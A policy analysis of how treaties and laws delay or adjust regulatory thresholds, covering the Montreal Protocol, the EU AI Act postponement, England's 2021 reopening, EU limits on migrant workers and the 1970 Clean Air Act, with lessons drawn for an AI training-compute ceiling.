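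Parties to the Montreal Protocol have changed its thresholds under Article 2(9), which allows "adjustments" to the size and timing of cuts for chemicals already on the treaty's list. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting, and the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment normally binds every party six months after official notice, even those that voted against it, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

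In 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. A 2007 adjustment brought forward developing countries' phase-out of HCFCs, a less harmful substitute, from 2040 to 2030.

No country can veto an adjustment, whereas MIRI's draft gives both of its founding powers a veto. The original voting rules also measured something like Plan A's "bargaining clout" by a country's share of consumption. An AI treaty could use a country's share of compute instead, but the United States and China own so much compute that together they would decide most votes. The critique of Plan A expresses doubt that China would join any arrangement in which it could be outvoted.

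### Exemptions for methyl bromide

The Protocol's parties have also let some users continue after a deadline. In 1997 they agreed that by 2005 developed countries would stop producing and importing methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, food stores and buildings. Congress then postponed the American ban from 2001 to 2005 to match.

A country could ask for a critical-use exemption if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Technical experts reviewed each request, and the parties then authorised a tonnage for a particular use and year. For 2005 they allowed about 16,000 tonnes across all developed countries. The United States received more than half, in these amounts:

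| Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 2011 | 2,055 |
| 2006 | 8,082 | 2012 | 1,023 |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 2013 | 562 |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 2014 | 442 |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 2015 | 377 |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 2016 | 235 |

In 2005, the first year of the ban, American exemptions exceeded the previous limit. They came to about 37% of the 1991 level, some of it from existing stocks, while the limit on production and imports in 2003 and 2004 had been 30%. An American environmental group sued, arguing that the Environmental Protection Agency had allowed more new production than the parties' decisions permitted. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce those decisions as law. An AI treaty whose technical body can change a threshold overnight would face the same difficulty unless each country's own law gave effect to the change.

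The treaty did not limit how many times a country could apply, but each exemption lasted only one year and the applicant had to show that it was looking for alternatives. The last American exemptions, for 2016, covered strawberry fields and cured pork. By the early 2020s, a handful of other countries were still asking for a few tens of tonnes in total. The ban never covered treating goods against pests for quarantine or just before shipping, which still uses around 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide.

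### Deferrals for developing countries

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person could postpone the first controls by ten years. The allowance was fixed and required no finding about technology or hardship.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 phases down HFCs, which replaced earlier coolants. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states must freeze their consumption in 2028, four years after most developing countries. A decision adopted with the amendment calls for a technology review four or five years before that date, to consider deferring the freeze by another two years if the industries concerned grow beyond a certain threshold, which it does not specify. The clause mentions only the freeze, so the 10% cut would presumably still be due in 2032, as under a catch-up rule.

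A country may leave the Protocol with a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, but members have a reason to stay because the treaty bars them from trading the listed chemicals with outsiders. An AI treaty could copy the adjustment vote and the expert review, and it could also copy the trade ban because only a few countries make advanced chips. Under the Protocol, limits apply again when a one-year exemption expires, whereas an AI ceiling would rise whenever the parties failed to renew a delay. A country that left the Protocol could damage the ozone layer only gradually, which gave the others time to respond, but one that left an AI treaty with its chips might need only months to do damage.

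## The European Union's postponement of its AI Act

The European Union postponed its AI Act's rules on high-risk systems in July 2026, six days before the first of them were due to apply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed something close to a delay power, with a trigger and long-stop dates, but legislators replaced it with two fixed dates.

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their use, regardless of size. One group, listed in Annex III, includes software that selects job applicants, scores borrowers or identifies people by their faces. The other, defined through Annex I, consists of AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. Providers of both kinds must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Providers of the largest general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to pose systemic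 risk if trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, have separate duties. The postponement did not affect those duties, which already applied.

The Act set its start dates in Article 113 and gave no official the power to move them. The Commission can amend several other parts of the Act on its own, but changing the dates required a new law agreed by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments.

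The EU postponed the AI Act's deadlines mainly because the technical standards were late. European standards bodies write these documents, called harmonised standards, and the law presumes that a company following them complies with the matching legal requirements. Without them, a company has to work out for itself what counts as adequate human oversight, for example, and may get it wrong. Many governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would check products.

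### A start date that depended on the Commission

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, would have tied the start of the rules to a Commission decision confirming that companies had adequate support to comply. The rules would have applied six months after that decision to the uses in Annex III and twelve months after it to AI in regulated products. If the Commission never adopted the decision, or adopted it too late, the rules would have applied anyway on two fixed dates.

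| High-risk systems | Original date | Commission's proposal | Law in force | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the decision, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 December 2026, for instance, the rules would have applied to hiring software from 1 June 2027 and to medical devices from 1 December 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have affected hiring software, because the long-stop date would have come first.

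As triggers for the new deadlines, the proposal mentioned harmonised standards, the Commission's own guidelines and common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can issue when standards are missing. It did not say which of these were essential, so the Commission could have started the countdown to the new deadlines without a full set of standards, or waited for one until the long-stop date. This was looser than some summaries suggest, including one by the Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), which described the deadlines as linked to the availability of harmonised standards.

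The Commission requests the standards and writes the guidelines, and under this arrangement it would also have decided whether they were adequate. Under pressure from industry, it could have delayed the rules by working slowly, without anyone having to defend a decision to delay. The long-stop dates limited how long it could delay them this way.

### Why legislators chose fixed dates

Two days after the proposal appeared, *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), published by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, warned that a package meant to simplify the rules could complicate them, particularly because nobody would know when the high-risk rules would start. If the law had taken effect in late July 2026 with the Commission's trigger in it, a company selling hiring software would have known only that its duties would begin between late January and early December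 2027. It would have had six months' notice of an early start, which is little time for a company that may have to redesign a product and document how it trained the software.

The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026 and, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports, inserted fixed dates. The Parliament's committees also wanted fixed dates, to provide predictability and legal certainty, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March.

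Legislators chose the Commission's two long-stop dates. The trigger could only have brought the rules into force earlier, so companies gained certainty and the longest postponement the Commission had offered. If the standards are ready in early 2027, the rules will still not apply until December, whereas under the Commission's version they could have applied from the summer or autumn. If the standards are late again, the rules would start on the same date under both versions.

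Legislators could have had certainty with a shorter delay by fixing earlier dates. That would have raised the risk that the standards would not be ready and that legislators would have to pass a second postponement. The late dates were a cautious choice for companies, but they made the people affected by high-risk systems wait longer for protection.

The negotiators were also short of time. *Inside Privacy*'s "MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI" noted that if the new law was not adopted by 2 August 2026, the original dates would apply, probably before the standards existed. That deadline affected other parts of the negotiation. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Belgium supported a Spanish proposal for a new prohibited use of AI but said it should not hold up the rest of the package. The negotiators probably found it easier to agree on two fixed dates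 than on a definition of adequate support.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, just over eight months after the Commission proposed it. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), the Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, by the law firm Garrigues, described the timing as the very last minute.

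Until the postponement became law, careful companies had to prepare to comply in August in case it failed to pass. Companies that risked waiting saved the money they would have spent on preparing.

The final law also sets deadlines for some of the Commission's preparations. The Commission must publish guidelines on how the AI Act fits with existing product rules by 1 August 2027, and guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after selling them by 2 September 2027. The second date leaves providers of Annex III systems only three months before their duties begin. According to a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, the Commission should have the necessary support ready in time. If it does not, the duties start anyway, unless legislators change the dates again.

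### Slow preparation and lost protection

The case for some delay is fairly strong. Rules that start before anyone has explained how to comply cost companies a lot and may protect people very little. Companies will interpret the rules differently, and the authorities meant to check compliance may not exist. The European Commission estimated that its whole package, including measures unrelated to the dates, could save between €297 million and €433 million.

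The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options that an assessment could usefully compare. That is hard to accept for the new dates, because the Commission could have compared a six-month postponement, a sixteen-month one, and a postponement only for the requirements that lacked standards. These options would have had different effects on the people whom high-risk systems are used to evaluate.

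If faulty software rejects a job applicant in 2027, the applicant will have fewer protections than the Act promised. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but they don't require the employer's supplier to have tested the software or documented its training data in the way the AI Act does. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, explains that the proposal changed timing and procedure but not the risk categories or substantive obligations. The Commission's argument that the proposal left fundamental rights unaffected relies on those obligations staying the same, but they offer no protection until they apply.

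Some of the postponement's effects will continue after it ends. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Union's new regulation clarifies that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before the start date can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. Hiring software that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay exempt indefinitely, whereas under the old dates it would have had to comply from its first day.

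The exemption's effect depends on what counts as a significant change. Most software changes often, so a strict reading would end many exemptions within a year or two. A lenient reading would give companies a reason to rush products out before December 2027 and then leave the design alone. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The postponement may also reward slow preparation. National governments were late in setting up their authorities, which became one of the official reasons for the delay, and the same governments then voted for it in the Council. Companies also help write European standards, so some of the people who could finish the standards sooner work for firms that benefit from delay. The Commission's trigger would have strengthened this incentive, because every month of slow work before the long-stop date would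 have postponed the rules by a month. Fixed dates remove the direct link between slow work and later rules. But legislators have already moved the dates once because preparations were late, so anyone who wants a second postponement now knows that evidence of late preparation can help justify one.

The incentive probably did not cause the first delay. Standards for such a fast-changing technology are hard to write, and there were ordinary reasons for the work to take longer than legislators had planned.

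Legislators were stricter about some other dates. Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. The Commission wanted to give systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to comply, but the final law gives them until 2 December 2026. New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, apply from the same day. A general postponement can evidently allow separate decisions on each duty, which may matter for AI scaling if some uses of larger models are much more dangerous than others.

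### Changing the 10^25 threshold

The Commission has more freedom over the compute threshold than over the dates. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it amend the threshold by delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers granted by legislators. The article allows such changes to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

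The Commission drafts the change, consults experts from the member states and sends it to the Parliament and the Council. They cannot rewrite it, but either can block it by objecting within three months. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament, including those who don't vote, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. If neither objects, the change takes effect after three months, or sooner if both confirm that they will not object.

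Either institution can extend the three months by another three. The European Union's regulation sets no condition for using this small delay power, so the Parliament could ask for more time simply because it had not made up its mind. Apparently, the period can be extended only once. A change to the threshold could therefore take effect three to six months after the Commission sends it, whereas legislators needed eight months to change the dates, even though they were hurrying.

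The Commission holds the power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the period ends. Either can revoke the power at any time, though acts already in force would stay in effect.

The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, whereas officials could only raise the one in the American FRONTIER bill. There are reasonable arguments for both. If algorithmic progress doubles the value of compute every nine months, a model trained in December 2026 with a little over 10^24 FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 10^25 when the Act took effect in August 2024. To keep covering models of the same capability, the Commission would have to cut the threshold to about a ninth of its present level. But the number of models above 10^25 is growing quickly, and many of them will be far behind the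 frontier. The Commission could raise the threshold to concentrate on the few most capable models, but it would then ignore smaller ones that would have counted as dangerous in 2024.

The Commission appears never to have used the power, which the Digital Omnibus left in place. The threshold remains at 10^25.

A legislature could use the same procedure to raise a ceiling on training compute. The regulator would draft each increase, and elected politicians would have three to six months to stop it. But because no vote in favour is needed, an increase would go ahead if the Parliament was divided or busy with something else. Emergency changes under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, lapse without unanimous approval. A cautious version of the European procedure would let reductions take effect unless someone objected, and require a vote in favour of each increase.

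### Duties that wait for automation

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has suggested an "automatability trigger", under which a duty on AI developers would take effect only once AI tools can automate compliance with it. Like the Commission's proposal, this would tie a rule's start date to the help available to companies, but the help would come from software instead of standards and guidelines.

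The attraction is that legislators could pass a rule early without imposing its full cost early. The rule would take effect once AI had made the paperwork cheap enough for small companies to afford. Faster progress in AI would therefore bring the rule into force sooner, whereas under the European plan a standards committee could delay the rules even while AI advanced rapidly.

The trigger would suit some duties much better than others. AI tools may soon be able to compile most of the technical documentation that the AI Act requires, but human oversight requires a person by definition. Somebody would also have to judge whether a tool was good enough. A tool that produces convincing documents may still miss the faults they are supposed to reveal, and a company that wanted to delay the duty could cite every such failure. AI may also become dangerous before it can automate compliance. A long-stop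 date like the Commission's would deal with that risk, though companies might then have to comply by hand.

All these delays postpone duties on developers, whereas delaying a higher ceiling would prolong a limit on them. When European standards are late, developers go on selling systems without meeting the new requirements. If a ceiling could rise only after a regulator confirmed that adequate tests and safeguards were ready, late preparation would keep developers from training larger models. They would want the tests finished quickly and might lend their best engineers to help, but they would also press the regulator to accept poor tests. That danger hardly arises in the European case, where a company that dislikes the rules gains more by calling the standards inadequate.

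The Commission's long-stop dates would also switch from protecting the public to protecting developers. An automatability trigger for a ceiling would be risky because the regulator would rely on AI tools to show that developers could safely train more capable AI.

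## Delaying the end of lockdown and of limits on migrant workers

England's plan for leaving lockdown in 2021 and the European Union's rules on workers from its new member states both removed restrictions in dated steps. Delaying a step kept people under restrictions for longer, just as a delay would keep AI developers under a ceiling for longer. In England, ministers judged before each step whether the country was ready. Under the EU's rules, a government needed stronger grounds each time it extended its limits, and it had to drop them after seven years.

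### Four steps, five weeks apart

In February 2021 England was in its third national lockdown, and more than 17 million people across the UK had received a vaccine against Covid-19. The Cabinet Office's *COVID-19 Response* (2021) set out a roadmap with four steps for lifting the restrictions in England. Each step had a "no earlier than" date, and the government described the dates as "wholly contingent on the data". Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, list what happened:

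| Step | Main changes | Earliest date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schools reopen, then small groups may meet outdoors from 29 March | 8 March | 8 March |
| 2 | Shops and hairdressers reopen, and pubs and restaurants may serve outdoors | 12 April | 12 April |
| 3 | Small groups may meet indoors, and pubs and restaurants may serve indoors | 17 May | 17 May |
| 4 | All legal limits on social contact end | 21 June | 19 July |

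The steps were at least five weeks apart because the effects of each one took about four weeks to appear in the data, and the government had promised the public and businesses a week's notice of each change. The data lagged because people had to catch the virus, fall ill and reach hospital before anyone could count them. The government moved faster within the first step, since outdoor meetings began on 29 March, only two weeks before the shops reopened.

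Before each step, the government would apply four tests: whether the vaccination programme was still succeeding, whether vaccines were preventing enough hospital admissions and deaths, whether infections risked a surge of patients that the National Health Service (NHS) could not cope with, and whether new variants had fundamentally changed the risk. The published tests contained no numbers, so ministers had to decide what counted as a pass. Larks's plan for AI leaves less to judgement at this stage, because its ceiling automatically stays in place until the regulator approves a model.

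### Why the last step moved to July

By June the Delta variant had largely replaced Alpha. England was recording about 8,000 cases a day, and the number was rising by about 64% a week, according to *Vaccination programme accelerated as Step 4 is paused* (Prime Minister's Office, 2021). Officials assessed the four tests in the 14 June edition of *COVID-19 Response* (COVID-19 Taskforce, 2021), a paper for the cabinet committee that managed the pandemic.

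England passed the two tests on vaccines because the programme was on schedule and two doses still protected people well. It failed the test on variants. Delta accounted for 96% of recently sequenced cases and spread much more easily than Alpha, and one vaccine dose gave only about 30% protection against symptoms. Early data also suggested that people with Delta might be twice as likely to need hospital treatment. Officials marked the hospital test "uncertain".

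SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), from the government's advisory group of epidemic modellers, shows the reason for that uncertainty. Every scenario for a 21 June reopening produced a large wave of hospital admissions, but its peak could be far below or far above that of January 2021. The peak was about a third as high if two doses prevented 95% of admissions instead of 86%, because this left 5% of the original risk instead of 14%. The peak also varied by a factor of five depending on whether Delta spread 20% more or 20% less easily than the modellers assumed. The group said it could not determine with confidence whether the NHS would cope.

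The benefit of waiting was easier to estimate. A four-week delay was expected to lower the peak in admissions by a similar proportion, a third to a half, under both optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about vaccines. Ministers therefore knew roughly how much a delay would help, but not whether the NHS needed one.

English hospitals admitted only 121 Covid-19 patients on 6 June, which on its own would have made a delay look excessive. But at the growth rate of 50% a week that the Prime Minister's Office reported, admissions would have doubled five times in about eight and a half weeks, reaching roughly the January peak. If ministers had waited for hospitals to fill up before acting, many of the people admitted in the following weeks would already have caught the virus.

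The five-week gap had also given the modellers less evidence than its designers intended. Their June paper used data up to 7 June, three weeks after step 3, but its estimate of how fast the virus was spreading described conditions about two weeks before that. The estimate therefore reflected only the first week or so of indoor mixing. Keeling and colleagues, who built one of the models at the University of Warwick, write that they could not reliably separate the effect of step 3 from the spread of Delta. Five weeks might have been enough to measure one of these changes if the other had not happened at the same time. Committees took up more of the gap. The modellers discussed their results on a Wednesday, the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, considered them on the Thursday, and ministers announced a decision the following Monday, a week before it would take effect.

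### What four more weeks were for

The delay gave the NHS time to vaccinate more people. The government shortened the interval between doses from twelve weeks to eight for people over 40, so that all who had received a first dose by mid-May could have a second by 19 July. The new date was also close to the school holidays, when children would mix less. SAGE expected the delay to prevent admissions and deaths, not just postpone them, and *SAGE 92 minutes* records its advice that most of the benefit would come in the first four weeks. Without the vaccinations and the holidays, a delay would mostly have postponed the same wave.

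Ministers still eased some restrictions during the delay, removing the 30-person limit on weddings from 21 June, relaxing some rules for care homes and allowing 10 to 15 large events as trials. They also planned to review the data after two weeks and could have brought the final step forward to 5 July, but did not. The roadmap put no limit on further delays. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was confident that four weeks would be enough but could not rule out a longer wait, according to the BBC's *Covid: Lockdown easing in England delayed to 19 July*.

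Under the roadmap, restrictions stayed until ministers were satisfied that the tests were met, but under the law they expired by default. The regulations that imposed them would have expired before 19 July, so ministers had to extend them to the end of 18 July and ask Parliament to vote on the extension. Parliament agreed by a large majority. If it had refused, the restrictions would soon have lapsed, whether or not the tests were met. An AI law could give a legislature the same control over delays by letting the ceiling expire unless it is extended, though a divided legislature might then remove the ceiling by accident because it could not agree on an extension.

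### Passing the tests with low confidence

The epidemic was much larger when ministers met again on 12 July. The 12 July edition of the COVID-19 Taskforce's *COVID-19 Response* (2021) reports that cases were rising about as fast as in the winter wave and that admissions were growing exponentially. But the NHS had given about 6.9 million more vaccine doses between 14 June and 9 July, and a smaller share of infected people now needed hospital treatment. By 19 July, 87.5% of adults in England had received one dose and 68.2% had received two, according to *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England*.

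Officials concluded that England had passed all four tests, but they had "low confidence" in the result on hospitals. Most scenarios now had lower peaks than earlier waves, but officials expected admissions to reach levels that would "challenge, if not overwhelm, the NHS". In public, the government announced that the latest data and modelling showed England had passed all four tests, but called the move "a balance of risks" (*Prime Minister confirms move to Step 4*).

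England failed the test on variants in June and passed it in July because officials had changed the baseline, not because Delta had become any less transmissible. In June, they compared the risk from Delta with the risk at the time of step 3, before Delta became dominant. In July, they noted that the risk from Delta had not changed significantly since their last review. A country will eventually pass a test of whether the risk has changed if officials keep updating the baseline. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it asked only whether a model was more dangerous than the last one it had reviewed.

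The case for reopening in July rested largely on the limited benefit of waiting longer. SAGE advised that a further delay would do much less good than the first and would push the wave towards autumn and winter, when hospitals are busier. None of the four tests covered this. Ministers were sensible to consider it, but anyone using the published tests to predict their decision would have missed one of its main reasons.

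### Judging the delay afterwards

Keeling and colleagues later compared the June projections with actual admissions. Projections using their default assumptions were too high, partly because vaccines worked better against Delta than the early data suggested, and partly because people became more careful as the variant spread. The projection with optimistic vaccine assumptions and a 19 July reopening came closer, and admissions stayed within its 95% range until September. But it had a single broad peak, whereas admissions stayed high for about four months. The model also left out the "pingdemic" of late July, when the NHS contact-tracing app sent so many people alerts to isolate that infections fell rapidly.

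The Warwick team was assessing its own model, and nobody can observe what would have happened if England had reopened on 21 June. The delay probably prevented fewer admissions than the default projections implied, since those projections started from too large a wave. A separate model in *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants* also projected that a month's delay would substantially reduce the wave, but this was also a forecast from June 2021, not a later check.

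The UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged this delay more favourably than many earlier decisions. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that all four UK governments had learned from previous lockdowns and delayed reopening to give the vaccination programme time. A year earlier, the UK government had lifted most restrictions in England despite advice that this was high-risk. But the inquiry also found some risk in the governments' approach in the second half of 2021. It thinks the consequences would have been disastrous if the vaccines had been less effective, or if the Omicron variant that arrived that winter had been as severe as earlier ones.

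An AI regulator could copy the minimum gap between steps and ask, as SAGE did, how much good each extra month would do. That would be much harder to answer for AI, because officials in 2021 knew roughly how many people the NHS could vaccinate in four weeks, while nobody knows how much safety research a year will produce. England could bring back restrictions if reopening went badly, but lowering an AI ceiling would not remove the models developers had already trained.

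### Two years, then three, then two

On 1 May 2004 ten countries joined the European Union. Eight were in central and eastern Europe, where wages were much lower than in most of the existing member states. EU law normally allows citizens of any member country to work in any other, and some governments feared a sudden inflow of workers. Germany and Austria, which border several of the new members, were especially worried. The accession treaty therefore let each of the fifteen existing members restrict workers from the eight countries for up to seven years, in three periods. (Workers from the other two new members, Cyprus and Malta, did not face these limits.)

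| Period | What a government needed to keep its limits | If it did nothing | Members with limits at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2004 to April 2006 | No reason or notice | Limits stayed | 12 |
| May 2006 to April 2009 | Notice to the European Commission | Limits ended | 8 |
| May 2009 to April 2011 | Notice, and a serious disturbance of its labour market or the threat of one | Limits ended | 2 |
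| From May 2011 | No longer allowed | Limits ended | 0 |

Governments needed a stronger justification at each stage to keep their limits. After two years the default also changed, so that from 2006 a government had to act to keep its labour market closed rather than to open it. The treaty also barred governments from making their rules stricter than they were when it was signed in 2003. Once a country had opened its market, it normally needed the Commission's agreement to restrict access again, so restoring a limit was harder than keeping one.

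Sweden opened fully on the first day. Ireland and the UK also let people come and work immediately but limited their access to benefits, and the UK required workers to register. Finland, Greece, Portugal and Spain opened in May 2006. Italy followed that July, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in 2007, France in 2008, and Belgium and Denmark in May 2009. Only Germany and Austria restricted access for all seven years.

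The rising burden seems to explain part of the fall from twelve countries to eight and then two, but other reasons clearly mattered as well. Italy, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and France all lifted their limits partway through the second period, when they could have kept them until 2009 without giving any reason. Belgium and Denmark are better evidence that the treaty's design had an effect, since they lifted theirs when they would have had to claim a serious disturbance to keep them.

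### A strict condition that nobody enforced in time

The condition for the last two years was easier to meet than its wording suggested, because a government had to notify the Commission but did not need its approval, and the treaty did not define a serious disturbance. Germany and Austria could point to the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, although Austria's claim was not obvious, since its unemployment rate was among the lowest in the EU. The Commission had encouraged governments to open their labour markets, but it did not take either country to court.

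The UK also used the final two years, to keep its registration scheme, and its Supreme Court later examined the condition much more closely. In 2019, eight years after the scheme had ended, the court ruled in the case of a Latvian woman whom officials had refused a pension benefit because of gaps in her registration. It found that the extension had been unlawful because it was disproportionate. The scheme placed a real burden on workers and employers, while the government's own advisers had expected it to do little for the labour market.

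The fixed end date protected most of the people affected better than the condition did, because Germany and Austria could stretch the meaning of "serious disturbance" but could not dispute that the limits had to end in April 2011.

### Where the workers went instead

Before 2004, economists led by Christian Dustmann estimated for the British government that about 5,000 to 13,000 people a year would come to the UK from the new member states. The estimate assumed that Germany would open its labour market too. About a million people had joined the UK's registration scheme by the time it closed in 2011. Not all of them stayed, but the forecast was still far too low.

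The limits seem to explain part of the error. A 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the German economist Herbert Brücker, found that migration had shifted away from countries that kept their limits. Most migrants from the eight countries had gone to Germany and Austria before 2004, but most went to the UK and Ireland afterwards. The Commission's first review, in 2006, had found no direct link between a country's limits and the number of arrivals, but it had less than two years of data. It is hard to say how much of the shift the limits caused, because the UK and Ireland also had strong economies and many young people in the new member states spoke English.

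Workers in some trades could also avoid the limits easily. The limits applied to employees but generally not to the self-employed, so a Polish tiler who could not take a job with a German company could set up a business and work for German customers. The Commission warned in 2008 that limits could encourage undeclared work.

When Germany opened its labour market in May 2011, the rush that opponents had feared did not happen. Many people who might once have moved there had already settled in Britain or Ireland, and their friends and relatives tended to follow them. Brücker argued that Germany had lost young, well-educated workers as a result. The delay gave German workers seven years to prepare, and unemployment in Germany fell over that period, though largely for other reasons. Brücker's study for the Commission estimated that migration from the new members had only very small effects on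 wages and unemployment in the receiving countries, which suggests that there had been little to prepare for.

### Proving readiness and proving harm

English ministers needed evidence that the country was ready before they lifted a lockdown restriction. By the final period, EU governments needed evidence of harm to keep their limits on migrant workers. Unclear evidence therefore favoured keeping restrictions in England, at least as ministers applied the tests in June. In the EU it should have favoured lifting the limits, but that depended on someone checking the governments' claims.

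The European rules required stronger evidence for later delays, but England's did not. Ministers in England could have applied the same four tests in August and again in September. The European design suited a fear that was likely to fade as wages in the new member states rose and employers adjusted. An AI regulator has less reason to expect the danger to fade while it waits, and each new step may be more dangerous than the last.

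A rising burden could still work for AI if it increased with each repeated delay of the same step and reset at the next step. Otherwise, a regulator that had delayed smaller models would find it harder to delay the largest ones. A final end date would be as risky for AI as any other long-stop date on a ceiling, whereas Germany risked only more competition for jobs when its limits expired. Just as the limits diverted workers to Britain and Ireland, a country that holds its ceiling down alone could drive developers to train their next models elsewhere.

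## The one-year suspension in the US Clean Air Act of 1970

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 gave carmakers about five years to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by roughly 90%. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend each deadline for one year only. Manufacturers asked for the delays because the schedule tightened the limits on them. EPA and Congress delayed the full cuts by five years for one pollutant, six for another and about two decades for the third.

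### Limits that no car could meet

The Act became law on 31 December 1970. It required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the rules allowed for 1970 models. Nitrogen oxides from 1976 models had to be 90% below the average EPA measured in 1971 cars. *Milestones*, an EPA timeline, gives the resulting limits as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. A car without controls emitted about 8.7, 87 and 3.5 grams per mile, respectively.

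Nobody knew how to build such a car for the mass market. Economists call this kind of law technology-forcing because industry has to invent something to comply, and Equitable Growth (2016) describes the 1970 Act as probably the most famous American example. Congress had reason to think that carmakers would not develop the technology unprompted, since the Justice Department had sued the four largest in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls. The companies thought the deadlines were impossible to meet. Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a page from an advocacy group that collects such warnings, quotes Ford's Lee Iacocca as saying that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

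Senator Howard Baker called the suspension clause a "realistic escape hatch". The text that the U.S. Congress passed allowed EPA to use it only if the agency determined that:

- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- all good-faith efforts had been made to meet the standards;
- the applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough to comply in time; and
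- neither a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences nor EPA's other information indicated that the technology was available.

The manufacturer therefore had to prove that it lacked the technology, and the deadline stood if EPA could not make all four findings. EPA had 60 days to hold a public hearing and decide. If it granted a suspension, it had at the same time to set interim standards as strict as available technology allowed, taking cost into account. Another clause barred EPA from extending any deadline by more than a year.

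The Act in effect used a catch-up rule. Suspending the 1975 deadline did not move the 1976 deadline, so a manufacturer that was granted an extra year would have to meet all three limits together in 1976.

### The refusal of 1972

Volvo applied for a suspension on 13 March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) soon followed. William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, refused all five on 12 May, the last of the 60 days he had to decide.

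He had data on about 500 test cars, most of them fitted with some form of catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Only one car had met the 1975 limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles, the distance over which the law required a car to stay clean. Ruckelshaus therefore relied on a prediction:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

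For Ford, EPA used deterioration factors of 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, it would pass with EPA's factor, at 0.24 grams, but fail with the Academy's, at 0.75. GM had done little testing with the most promising type of catalyst, so EPA took the emissions of GM cars without converters and estimated how much a converter tested mainly on Fords would remove.

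The Academy had reported in January that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", though it thought the larger manufacturers might be able to meet the standards under certain conditions. Ruckelshaus considered the report consistent with his refusal.

### Which mistake would cost more

The four American companies went to court. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to EPA on 10 February 1973, largely because the judges disagreed with the agency about whether wrongly denying the suspension would be worse than wrongly granting it.

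George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, had argued that wrongly refusing a suspension would be easier to correct than wrongly granting one. If EPA refused a suspension and nobody could meet the standard, it could relax the standard later. If it granted one and the technology turned out to exist, companies would already have planned around the delay, and EPA probably could not take it back.

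The court thought that relaxing a standard at the last minute would do serious damage. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM, and might prepare its factories for the strict standard only for EPA to relax it because GM could not comply. Ford would then be at a disadvantage, because the judges expected emission controls to make cars more expensive and less pleasant to drive. Refusing a suspension could also cut car production in a country where about one job in seven depended on it. EPA could in theory have shut the industry down, but the court thought it never would. Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's main sponsor, had said he expected Congress to step in first.

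The court found, however, that a one-year delay would do relatively modest harm to air quality. Rules for 1974 models already required cuts of 80% in hydrocarbons and 69% in carbon monoxide from uncontrolled levels. Strict standards might even increase pollution for a while if buyers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones.

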